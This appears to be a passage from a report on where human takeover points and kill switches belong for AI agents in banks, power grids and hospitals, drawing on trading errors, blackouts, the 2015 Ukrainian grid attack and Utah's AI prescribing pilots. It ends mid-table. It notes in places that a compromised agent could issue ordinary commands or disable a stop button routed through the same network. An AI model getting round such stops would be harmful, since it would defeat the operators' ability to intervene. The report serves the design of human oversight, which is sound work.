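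A warning that people can dismiss can't be relied on to stop a mistaken order. On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. According to UK regulators, the bank's automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. The trader overrode a pop-up warning without having to read all of it, and the other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and share prices in several European markets briefly fell. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* explains that ESMA drew on this crash for guidance it published in February 2026, which covers both hard blocks and soft ones that people can override.

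These US and EU rules apply to trading, so they would not require a kill function for the invented bank's release agent. Copying them would still be sensible, especially the rule that disables a program after too many repetitions.

### What supervisors say about agents

Few UK financial firms give AI agents much freedom. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of these firms in October, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of firms that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions that people control. Agents could act within set restrictions at 46% of firms and had "conditional autonomy" at 22%, but only 2% gave them broad autonomy.

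*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, points out that only about 100 firms completed the full survey. Fewer than a tenth of firms expected agents to execute trades within a year. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, yet only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth. A bank that does not know how a supplier's agent works has even more reason to put the stop at its own gateway.

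The Bank of England has become more concerned over the past year. In October 2025, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons, 2025) reported that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time. By November 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported Hall's warning that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers. The committee still thinks agents have limited use in the most important financial functions. But Business Quarter reports that the committee thinks agents could speed up movements of deposits and leave banks and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent works as intended. The committee wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority.

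In *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is unlikely to be realistic. She also raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. In September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

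China's experience suggests that trading agents might rush to sell before a market-wide switch took effect. The Bank could test for this before building such a switch. It and the Bank for International Settlements already run Project Logos, which puts AI portfolio managers into a simulated market.

The FCA has so far relied mainly on existing rules. Its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, told Reuters in December 2025 that the main new risk was how fast agents act, and that the FCA would hold senior managers responsible for wrongdoing (The Star, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). The FCA's *The Mills Review* argues against rushing to write new rules, but predicts that the risk will shift from individual firms to the whole system as AI moves from recommending actions to taking them. In November the FCA set out its expectations for firms and technology suppliers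 in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026).

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. MAS explicitly includes AI agents in the guidelines and asks financial firms to match their human oversight, testing and continued monitoring to the risk.

### Proposed takeover points

The table applies this to trading and to the invented bank's payments. "Evidence" means a real event supports the trigger and its place in the chain. The Flash Crash is an example of a stop in use, and Knight's failure shows the cost of not having one. All the fallbacks except the exchange's are inferences. The payment times, including the seven minutes staff need to step in, come from the invented bank's figures, so a real bank would have to measure its own.

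| Takeover point | Trigger | Who acts | Time available | Fallback | What cannot be undone | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the market opens | A trading server reports an error | Duty engineer keeps it disconnected | Up to 89 minutes at Knight | Another broker handles customers' orders | Nothing has happened yet | Evidence: Knight |
| As orders leave the firm | More orders go out than came in, or positions pass the firm's limit | A program blocks orders until a designated person restarts them | Seconds at Knight's pace | Staff manage open positions, and another broker takes new orders | Executed trades | Evidence: Knight |
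| At the exchange | A chain of automatic sales threatens to push the price too far | The exchange's software pauses trading for a few seconds | Too little for a person | Traders can still enter and cancel orders | Trades made before the pause | Evidence: one event, in 2010 |
| When a sanctions list loads | It is much shorter than the previous day's | A program holds the queue, and a supervisor checks the list | Five minutes before the first affected payment leaves | Staff screen urgent payments by hand | Nothing, if the hold starts in time | Inference |
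| Before a payment leaves the bank | The total sent passes a limit, or a large payment goes to a new recipient | A program holds payments, and staff release or cancel them | The length of the hold, which must exceed seven minutes | A fixed-rule program pays familiar recipients | Payments already settled at other banks | Inference from trading controls |
| When the payment account runs low | The balance falls to £115 million | A program takes over from the liquidity agent | One minute | A fixed-rule program brings in reserves | Payments already sent | Inference |
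| When withdrawals surge | Outflows are far above normal | A program slows large withdrawals, and a senior manager decides on any full stop | Possibly only minutes if customers use agents | Wages and small payments continue | Withdrawals already paid, and lost confidence | Inference, partly from China in 2016 |

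## Where should takeover points sit in an electricity grid?

A grid operator can't hold back electricity the way a bank can hold a payment for a few minutes while staff check it. People therefore have to take over while the service keeps running, and in the fastest parts of the grid they can't take over at all.

### Layers of control

A grid's *frequency*, the number of cycles its alternating current completes per second, falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. It is normally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. Several layers of control keep frequency and voltage within limits.

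| Layer | Typical speed | What acts | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | About a tenth of a second | A *protective relay* detects a fault and opens a circuit breaker | Choose its settings in advance |
| First frequency response | Seconds | Generators and batteries adjust their own output | Decide in advance how much to keep in reserve |
| Automatic generation control | Seconds to minutes | A central program sends power plants new targets | Suspend it and set targets by hand |
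| Dispatch | Often every five minutes | A program calculates how much each plant should produce | Override an instruction |
| Planning | Hours to days | Staff and programs schedule plants and maintenance | Change or reject the plan |

A short calculation shows why the fastest layers leave no time for people. When a power plant fails, the spinning generators that remain give up some of their stored energy, which slows the fall in frequency. The initial rate of the fall is

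rate = (*P* × *f*) / (2 × *E*)

where *P* is the missing power, *f* is the normal frequency and *E* is the energy stored in the generators. Suppose a 50-hertz grid with 100,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy loses 2,000 megawatts (MW). Its frequency starts to fall by half a hertz per second. If relays disconnect customers at 49 hertz to save the rest of the grid, they will do so after two seconds unless other plants respond first.

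People can still control the fast layers by choosing the settings in advance. A relay acts in milliseconds, but an engineer may have chosen its settings months earlier. If an AI agent proposes new settings, the takeover point belongs before they take effect, when people have plenty of time to check them.

### Why a grid has no off position

When an agent that dispatches power plants is stopped, the plants usually keep following their last instructions while demand changes. Suppose demand in a regional grid rises by 50 MW a minute in the morning and operators pause the dispatch agent. Automatic generation control covers the growing gap from a reserve of 600 MW, which lasts 12 minutes. If staff need eight minutes to notice the pause, understand it and start another dispatch program, they have four minutes to spare. With only 300 MW in reserve, it would run out two minutes before they finished.

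The operator could therefore let the agent dispatch plants only while the reserve exceeds 400 MW, the amount eight minutes of rising demand would use. Below that level, a conventional program would take over automatically, as in the Simplex architecture. A sudden plant failure would use up the reserve much faster, so a real limit would need to be higher.

A grid that is completely switched off is not in a safe state either. Most large power plants need electricity to start, so operators have to begin with the few that don't and rebuild the grid in stages. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that this took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain after the blackout of April 2025.

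### Alarms that failed silently in 2003

That blackout and the two earlier events below did not involve AI agents, but each shows what people need in order to take over a grid.

On August 14, 2003, a blackout hit an area of the northeastern US and Ontario with about 50 million people. It began in Ohio, where the control room alarm program at the utility FirstEnergy had stalled shortly after 14:14, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The control system kept collecting correct measurements, but the operators got no warning that the alarms had stopped.

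At 14:41 the main server failed and its programs moved automatically to a backup. The alarm program was already stalled when it moved, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. The IT staff restarted the main server by 15:08. Their checks showed every program running, so they thought they had fixed the problem. But they did not ask the operators whether the alarms worked, and the alarms were still frozen.

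Between 15:05 and 15:42, FirstEnergy lost three major power lines after they touched overgrown trees. Neighboring grid operators and a nuclear plant called about possible problems, but FirstEnergy's operators did not connect the clues, and they dismissed one report because their own system showed no sign of the problem. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the body that sets North America's grid reliability standards, reports that the operators took more than 90 minutes to begin to suspect the alarms. They then discussed a full restart of the control system with the IT staff but decided against it, partly because they would have had even less information while it restarted.

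The loss of a fourth line at 16:05:57, about 24 minutes after the third, set off the uncontrollable part of the collapse. The usual remedy, cutting back scheduled power transfers, takes 30 to 60 minutes, which was too long, so the remaining option was to disconnect some customers deliberately. Investigators said this could have prevented the blackout, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to do it, but they did not understand how serious the situation was.

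An agent that monitors the grid could fail in the same way, and operators could take the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine. A watchdog that only checked whether the program was running would have missed the fault after 15:08. A better test sends a harmless false reading through the whole system every few minutes and checks that an alarm appears on the operator's screen. The fallback should also start from checked data instead of copying the failed program's state. Staff should be able to restart the agents without losing their view of the grid.

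The *Operating Procedure Manual* (2026) of ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, lists a serious loss of monitoring or control lasting 30 continuous minutes as a separate event. Thirty minutes is too long to wait before taking over, since FirstEnergy's operators had less time than that after losing the third line.

### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On December 23, 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing center, describe the attack in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). The attackers had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. They used stolen passwords to reach the control system, locked the operators out of their workstations and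 opened the breakers with the companies' own software.

The attackers also made it hard for operators to take back control. They damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even from a recovered workstation. They wiped computers, and at one or more of the companies they set backup power supplies to switch off and flooded a call center with calls.

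The companies switched to manual operation, with crews closing breakers at the substations, and restored power within several hours. They could do this because the breakers still worked by hand and they had people who knew how to operate them. Their control systems took much longer to recover, and two months later the companies were still operating under constraints.

An agent with an operator's permissions could cause the same outage using only ordinary commands. Staff could not rely on a stop button that worked through the same network, because whatever had taken over the agent might have disabled the button too. SANS and E-ISAC recommend a quick way to pause commands from equipment that operators no longer trust, and limits on which parts of the grid each workstation can control. A grid operator could limit each agent in a similar way, and also cap how many breakers it may open before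 a person confirms the next one.

### Twenty-four seconds in Spain

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 was the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, published the findings of a 49-member panel that blamed many interacting factors.

Voltage tends to rise when power lines are lightly loaded. Operators can lower it with *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb *reactive power*. Reactive power is the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Many generators absorb it too, but they disconnect to protect themselves when the voltage gets too high. They then stop absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and more generators disconnect.

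ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's press briefing, gives the final sequence:

- **12:32:57:** Spain loses 355 MW of generation near Granada.
- **12:33:16:** Another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz.
- **12:33:17:** A further 928 MW disconnects across five provinces.
- **12:33:19:** Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe.
- **12:33:21:** The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect.

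Automatic systems disconnected customers, as designed, but could not stop the collapse. Those systems deal with a shortage of power, but this collapse began with high voltage. Disconnecting customers lightens the load on the lines, which can raise the voltage further.

At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some reactors when the voltage was low during earlier *oscillations*, unwanted swings in the flow of power across the grid. They had calmed the oscillations, but the measures they used raised the voltage. They had to connect reactors manually and did not have time to connect the rest.

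The last useful takeover point came before 12:32:57. After that, only automatic equipment could have acted in time. This equipment need not be AI, since ENTSO-E considers the solutions technically feasible already. Voltage had begun to vary noticeably at about 10:30, so operators had up to two hours to increase their safety margin, although they could not have known that a blackout was coming. A shrinking margin, such as high voltage with few reactors ready to connect, should therefore trigger human takeover.

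### What AI does in control rooms

Most documented AI systems in grid control rooms advise people and don't operate equipment. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes decision-support tools that give operators real-time recommendations. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a research review, covers GAIA, a language model for power dispatch that leaves final decisions to human dispatchers, and DrAgent, which explains faults from recorded disturbances. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) proposes another advisory system for control rooms that works with a *digital twin*, a computer model of the grid.

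| System | What it does | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISO's outage agents | Check maintenance requests and monitor critical outages | Human reviewers | In live use, according to the supplier |
| ERCOT's machine learning | Forecasts and gives recommendations | Operators | Decision support, described in 2025 |
| GAIA | Recommends how to dispatch power plants | Dispatchers | Research |
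| DrAgent | Analyzes faults and shows its reasoning | Operators | Research |
| Sichuan's AI platform | Handles forecasting, dispatch and trading for a 10-gigawatt complex | Unclear from public reports | Launched in July 2026 |

Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI to help manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Wilden reports that uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use among utilities.

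Some researchers are preparing for agents with more authority. AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for electricity, rail and air traffic networks, helped produce *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025). In the framework's most automated mode, AI carries out simple functions by itself and a person decides how to combine them. After a fault, the system must return to a less automated mode that gives the person more detailed control. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) similarly accepts greater autonomy only where people can monitor the AI, interrupt it and take control in time.

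People can take over in time in the planning layer, and in the dispatch layer if there is enough reserve, but not in the protection layer. *Assured autonomy* (2025) argues that faster control needs programs that behave predictably and always respect the grid's limits, and that language models are better suited to explaining results. The Spanish collapse supports part of this argument, because people were too slow and a language model that takes several seconds per step would hardly have been a better choice.

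An agent that only advises can also gain influence without gaining authority. CAISO's reviewers keep the final say, but Khuhro reports that reviewing the outage requests takes about 40 hours of staff time for each day of outages. The reviewers have little reason to use the agents if they must repeat all that work. Khuhro also describes a conference panel where someone asked how to catch critical events that a model misses, and part of the answer was that people provide a second line of defense. FirstEnergy's experience is a reason for caution, because people who rely on alarms may not look for problems when no alarm sounds. Reviewers could check a random sample of the requests the agents did not flag.

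### Keeping the fallback usable

Grids have an advantage over many other services because conventional automation already runs them. A grid operator that adds a dispatch agent can keep the existing dispatch program running alongside it on the same live data. Staff can then switch to a program that already has a current plan, and differences between the two plans may reveal a fault in the agent. The December 2025 guidance on AI in industrial equipment likewise recommends a route back to conventional automation or manual control.

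This fallback will deteriorate unless engineers update the old program whenever a new plant or line joins the grid. Staffing can also shrink. If CAISO's agents failed for a day, five people would each have to work an eight-hour shift to cover the agents' 40 hours of work. An operator that had moved those people to other jobs would have to postpone maintenance.

Manual switching also depends on the number of people available. Suppose a utility has nine crews and each substation takes 40 minutes, including travel. The crews could restore 27 substations in two hours, but 270 would take 20 hours. Manual switching becomes impossible if replacement equipment has no manual controls on site. Utilities should check for these controls before buying equipment, and practice restoring power without the control system.

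Manual control isn't always safer, as Spain's hand-operated reactors showed. A sensible division is to automate actions that must happen within seconds and keep manual control for restoration, when crews have hours and the computers may be unavailable.

### When many agents stop or return together

A takeover that is safe for one agent can be dangerous when thousands of agents stop together. Suppose agents from one supplier manage 200,000 electric car chargers that draw 7 kilowatts each, or 1,400 MW in total. If the supplier withdraws the model and the chargers switch off, the grid has 1,400 MW too much power. If they all restart at once, the grid is 1,400 MW short, and in the earlier example with 100,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy, the frequency would start to fall by 0.35 hertz per second.

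Data centers already cause similar problems. NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) reports that since 2022 NERC has analyzed numerous events in which data centers and other computing sites unexpectedly disconnected, and that planning studies had not predicted these losses. A draft alert in the same document advises grid planners to find out how quickly each site can change its demand, and at what voltage and after what delay it will reconnect. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* recommends clearer communication between operators and large users, and possible controls on rapid changes. These events involved electrical equipment, not agents, but the grid responds to lost demand the same way whatever the cause.

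ENTSO-E found that some generators in the Spanish blackout changed their output so quickly that the effect on voltage was comparable to switching equipment on or off. Many agents reacting to the same electricity price could cause such a change without any fault. Grid operators should therefore limit how fast each agent, and all of them together, can change supply or demand.

The same limit should apply to a return to service. British rules require smart car chargers to wait for a random time, normally up to ten minutes, before they respond to a signal. That delay would spread the 1,400 MW over ten minutes, or about 140 MW a minute. Spreading it over half an hour would reduce the rate to 47 MW a minute, close to the morning rise in the invented grid. Each charger also needs its own fallback schedule, so that losing the agent doesn't immediately change its demand.

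### Proposed takeover points

"Evidence" and "inference" mean the same in this table as in the bank's table. Nobody has shown that these takeover points work with AI agents. The dispatch figures come from the invented grid.

| Takeover point | Trigger | Who acts | Time available | Fallback | What cannot be undone | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a maintenance outage or new relay settings take effect | The agent used old data, or a conventional study disagrees | An engineer rejects or postpones the change | Hours to days | Staff review urgent requests and postpone the rest | Nothing has happened yet | Inference |
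| When monitoring fails | A test alarm does not reach the operator's screen | A separate program alerts the shift supervisor, who pauses changes by agents | About 50 minutes in 2003 before the first major line failed | Staff check measurements directly and call neighboring operators | Nothing, if staff act before equipment fails | Evidence: 2003 |
| Before a dispatch instruction reaches a plant | It breaks a limit, or the reserve falls below 400 MW | A program blocks the agent and switches to the fallback | Eight minutes at the 400 MW limit | The conventional dispatch program | Power already produced or bought | Inference |
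| When lines are close to failing | Further losses could start a collapse, and other remedies are too slow | The operator disconnects some customers | About 24 minutes in 2003 | Planned power cuts that protect hospitals where possible | Harm to customers who lose power | Evidence: 2003 |
| When the voltage margin shrinks | Voltage is high and few reactors are ready | Operators increase the margin early, and automatic equipment handles sudden changes | Up to two hours before the collapse in 2025, then 24 seconds | Automatic reactors and generators that control voltage | Customers' losses if the grid collapses | Evidence: 2025 for the trigger, inference for automatic reactors |
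| Where commands enter substations | Breakers open without an operator's order | Staff cut off remote commands by a separate route | Possibly only minutes | Crews operate the breakers by hand | Damage to equipment and harm from lost power | Evidence: 2015 |
| When many agents stop or return | Supply or demand changes faster than the agreed limit | Local devices slow the change, and the operator controls the return | Seconds | Each device follows its own schedule, with random delays | Harm from any emergency power cuts | Inference from data center disconnections |

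## Where should takeover points sit in a hospital?

A hospital combines the difficulties of a bank and a power grid, because staff can't take back an injection or simply switch off a ventilator. The right place for a takeover point depends on the kind of work the agent does.

### Three kinds of agent work

| Work | Example | How urgent it is | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a patient directly | Adjusting an anesthetic or insulin | Seconds to hours | Staff can stop the flow, but the drug in the body keeps acting |
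| Ordering and prescribing | Ordering a blood test or renewing a prescription | Minutes in an emergency, days for a renewal | Staff can cancel an order until somebody carries it out |
| Running beds, staff and supplies | Assigning a bed or restocking blood | Usually hours | Staff can change the plan, but a patient can't regain lost time |

One mistake can pass through all three. Suppose a patient weighs 70 kilograms (154 pounds), but someone records the weight as 154 kilograms. The patient needs heparin, a blood thinner, at 18 units per kilogram per hour, so an ordering agent requests 2,772 units an hour instead of 1,260. A second agent checks the order against the same record and finds nothing wrong. The pump starts, and a bed agent moves the patient to a ward where nurses check less often.

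Stopping the ordering agent at this point doesn't stop the pump, and even after the pump is stopped, the excess heparin stays in the blood for hours unless staff give a drug that counteracts it. The pump was the last dependable place to catch the error. A fixed limit of 2,000 units an hour there would have blocked the order whatever the record showed, although nurses would need a way to override it for heavier patients.

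### Handing a patient back to clinicians

The most detailed advice on such handovers concerns *physiologic closed-loop devices*, which measure something in the patient's body and adjust treatment automatically. For example, an anesthesia machine might set the dose according to brain activity. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices, and its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives manufacturers recommendations. These are not binding and include little specific advice on machine learning, so they can serve as a model for designing AI agents but not as a set of rules.

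A device enters a *fallback mode* when it detects a fault and stops its normal operation. For example, if a sensor comes loose, a device that delivers a drug can alert the user and continue at a preset rate. That rate no longer adjusts to the patient, so it is safe only for a limited time. The FDA advises manufacturers to consider how quickly users can react and whether they have the necessary training and access to the controls. The fallback should not make it harder for a person to take over.

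That person has to know how much of the drug is still working. Suppose a patient's glucose is 220 mg/dL, the target is 120, and each unit of insulin lowers it by 50. A nurse who knows only these numbers would give two units. But if the pump delivered two units just before it failed, those units alone will bring the glucose down to 120. Two more would bring it down to 20, which could kill the patient.

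Insulin that has not yet taken effect is a kind of in-flight action, and the FDA suggests that devices count it toward the limit on the total dose. At a handover, the device should show how much drug it delivered automatically, the history of vital signs, why the mode changed and how to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, it should prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime.

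Automation can also hide the need for a takeover. If a patient is slowly bleeding, a device that controls blood pressure may keep increasing the dose of a drug that raises it. The pressure stays normal, so the alarm that would have alerted a nurse never sounds. To prevent this, the FDA recommends displaying current and past doses, with alarms where necessary. The device should also warn the user if it has been delivering the maximum dose for longer than expected without reaching its target. The invented bank's liquidity agent needed a similar alarm on its top-ups.

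Two devices on the same patient can interfere with each other, like agents in a network. Anesthetics tend to lower blood pressure, so a second device may be giving a drug to raise it. If a clinician stops only the anesthetic, the patient's pressure may rise too far before the second device adjusts. The clinician needs to see both devices on one screen, and stopping one should temporarily limit the other.

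When a device's instructions rely on the user to notice danger and intervene, the FDA wants test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. The December 2025 guidance on AI in industrial equipment includes no such check.

### How often do insulin pumps hand back control?

Automated insulin pumps provide unusually good data on handovers because they record each exit from automatic mode. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* covers 4,120 users of the Medtronic pump. On average, each pump was in automatic mode 94.1% of the time and left it 0.9 times a week, with 0.4 of those exits triggered by the pump and 0.5 by the user. At that rate, nurses on a ward with 30 such patients would deal with about four exits a day, and possibly more, since hospital patients are sicker than most home users.

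An earlier model, the 670G, handed back control more often. Ozer, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart in the Medtronic 670G*, compared two types of insulin in 37 adults. The participants had agreed to stay in automatic mode at least 80% of the time, but they spent about 31% of it in manual mode. The study recorded 1,194 exits:

| Cause of the exit | Number | Share |
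|---|---|---|
| Glucose stayed too high | 359 | 30% |
| The pump had delivered its maximum or minimum for too long | 338 | 28% |
| The user turned off automatic mode or suspended the pump | 180 | 15% |
| Unidentified | 317 | 27% |

More than half of the exits therefore came when the pump was having trouble controlling the patient's glucose or had reached its limits. As Bainbridge warned, people tend to get control back when the task is hardest. The 670G made some of these handovers less abrupt. After too long at its maximum or minimum rate, it delivered a fixed "safe" rate for 90 minutes before leaving automatic mode.

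These counts allow a rough estimate of how long users stayed out of automatic mode. Users of the newer pump spent about ten hours a week outside it, or 11 hours per exit. A few users who left it off for days could account for much of that average. The counts don't show what users did in the minutes after an exit.

The review *Closed-loop systems* reports that 33% of adults had stopped using the older model after 12 months and 30% of children after six. The main reasons included sensor errors, too many alarms, calibration and fingerstick glucose checks. Handing over too often can thus lead people to stop using a device. Hospitals should also expect more handovers at the beginning. In *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, exits from automated control among children and adolescents fell from 8.4 a week in the first two weeks to 4.2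 in the third month.

A hospital can't use the figures for insulin pumps to plan human takeover of anesthesia, because an anesthetic can become dangerous within minutes. Insulin acts over hours, so a patient at home usually has time to respond.

### Working without computers

A hospital that stops its ordering agents needs another way to order tests and drugs. It already needs one when its *electronic health record* (the system that holds patients' notes, results and orders) is unavailable.

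*Patient safety jeopardized by EHR downtime, JAMIA says* (Davis) describes a study of 80,381 safety reports from three years at a large health system in the mid-Atlantic US. Researchers found 76 reports of incidents that happened while the electronic health record (EHR) was down. About half involved laboratory work, where staff struggled to match samples to patients and often had to draw them again. Another 14.5% involved medication. In 46% of the incidents, staff had no downtime procedure or did not follow it. Only 28% of the reports described staff carrying one out successfully.

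The last two figures probably make downtime procedures look worse than they are, because a procedure that works well seldom leads to a safety report. But staff don't report every incident, so the true number was probably higher than 76. The problem with samples is the most useful finding for a designer. A hospital could keep preprinted labels on every ward, or a printer that works without the network.

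Moving to paper can introduce errors. Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019), in *A review of prescribing & administration errors associated with a critical care*, examined an unplanned outage at a London hospital. They compared the paper drug charts of 47 critical care patients with the electronic prescriptions and found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy. Pharmacists had double-checked charts during the outage, but not consistently.

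Even a planned fallback can be slow. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a 90-minute shutdown that began at 2:00 a.m. in a hospital with 1,936 inpatients. Staff placed 22 orders through a backup program, and each took almost 19 minutes on average to complete. They would place far more orders during a shutdown on a weekday morning. A patient who needs an emergency drug can't wait 19 minutes, so staff also need to be able to order by phone or in person.

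Computers can fail at many hospitals on the same day. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (34%). They examined nearly 1,100 internet-based services and classed 239 as directly related to patient care.

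CrowdStrike objected to the study, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*. The researchers scanned the hospitals' networks over the internet. Such scans can show that a service has stopped responding, but not why, or whether a patient was harmed. The outage still exposes a weakness in many fallback plans. If the agents, the supervisor's screen and the backup ordering program all run the same security software, one update can disable them all. At least part of the fallback should run on different software or on paper.

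Sending patients to other hospitals has its own dangers. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* cites a study of hospitals near one under cyberattack. Among people whose hearts had stopped outside a hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack. The study covered one attack and few patients, so the size of the fall is very uncertain.

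### Do clinicians lose the skill to take over?

A fallback that relies on clinicians works only if they can still do the job without AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In late 2021, four Polish centers began using AI to detect these growths but still performed some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the change with those from the three months after, more than 1,400 in total.

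Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unaided examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of them afterward, HMP Global Learning Network reports. That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examinations. The 95% confidence interval is 16 to 105, so the true effect could be small or very large.

Budzyń and Romańczyk told The Hospitalist that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". It appeared at several centers and among most of the doctors, all of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after AI arrived. Tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths even if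 their skill was intact. Yuichi Mori, a co-author, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they were used to the AI's help, much as people in the out-of-the-loop experiments became passive. The study itself suggests that clinicians can become less motivated and focused without AI. This habit might disappear soon after doctors learn that the AI is off, whereas a lost skill would take practice to rebuild. Tracking the same doctors for several months after the AI is removed would help distinguish the two.

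A hospital can't wait for that answer, because its fallback would be weaker either way. It could schedule regular sessions without AI and monitor the detection rate, but patients in those sessions might get a worse examination. It might do less harm to hide the AI's marks until the doctor has examined a section of the bowel, then show them before the doctor moves on. Nobody has established that either method works.

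### Utah's staged release of control

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments for the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, physicians review prescriptions after the AI issues them, and after that they check a weekly sample.

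The approval gate can prevent bad prescriptions for the first 100 patients, but the later reviews can only detect them afterwards. A fault that affects one patient in 200 has a 39% chance of appearing among the first 100 patients and a 92% chance of appearing by the 500th. It would probably first appear after the approval gate had been removed.

A weekly sample takes even longer to reveal a fault. If the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, 2% of them are faulty and a physician checks 20, the physician has about a 33% chance of seeing a faulty one each week. Finding the first would take three weeks on average, and by then about 12 patients would have received a faulty prescription.

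Utah already had a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. It covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterward. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, instead gives the figure as 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by a random check of about 10%. The difference matters because 250 reviews spread over all 192 drugs would include very few of each.

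In the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Without review, the AI would have renewed about 65 prescriptions per 1,000 cases against a physician's judgment. Some of these disagreements may have been harmless differences of opinion. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, but the state has begun an independent review.

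A review schedule based on the number of patients doesn't specify when the AI should be stopped. Utah could set a limit in advance, such as one dangerous prescription or a given rate of disagreement with reviewers, and again require human approval of every prescription if the AI reaches it. A major change to the AI should also restart the count, since results from the first 500 patients would be weak evidence of how a new version performs.

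A recall would have to reach patients at different stages. Pharmacies could cancel the prescriptions they hadn't yet filled. Patients who had started treatment would need a message telling them whether to stop, and a physician might need to examine those who had finished. The recall would require a record, like the labels on the bank's payments, of which version of the AI wrote each prescription and what information it used.

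Stopping the acne AI is fairly safe because most patients can wait for an appointment, but stopping the renewal AI is safe only until patients run out of tablets. Doctronic argues in its own favor that someone who can't get an appointment for three weeks might skip blood pressure pills (Medical Economics, 2026). Pausing renewals therefore requires enough physicians to take over, or permission for pharmacists to provide a short supply.

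### Proposed takeover points

The labels "evidence" and "inference" mean the same as in the tables for banks and grids. The evidence comes from older devices, computer outages and one AI tool, not from networks of agents in hospitals.

| Takeover point | Trigger | Who acts | Time available | Fallback | What cannot be undone | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
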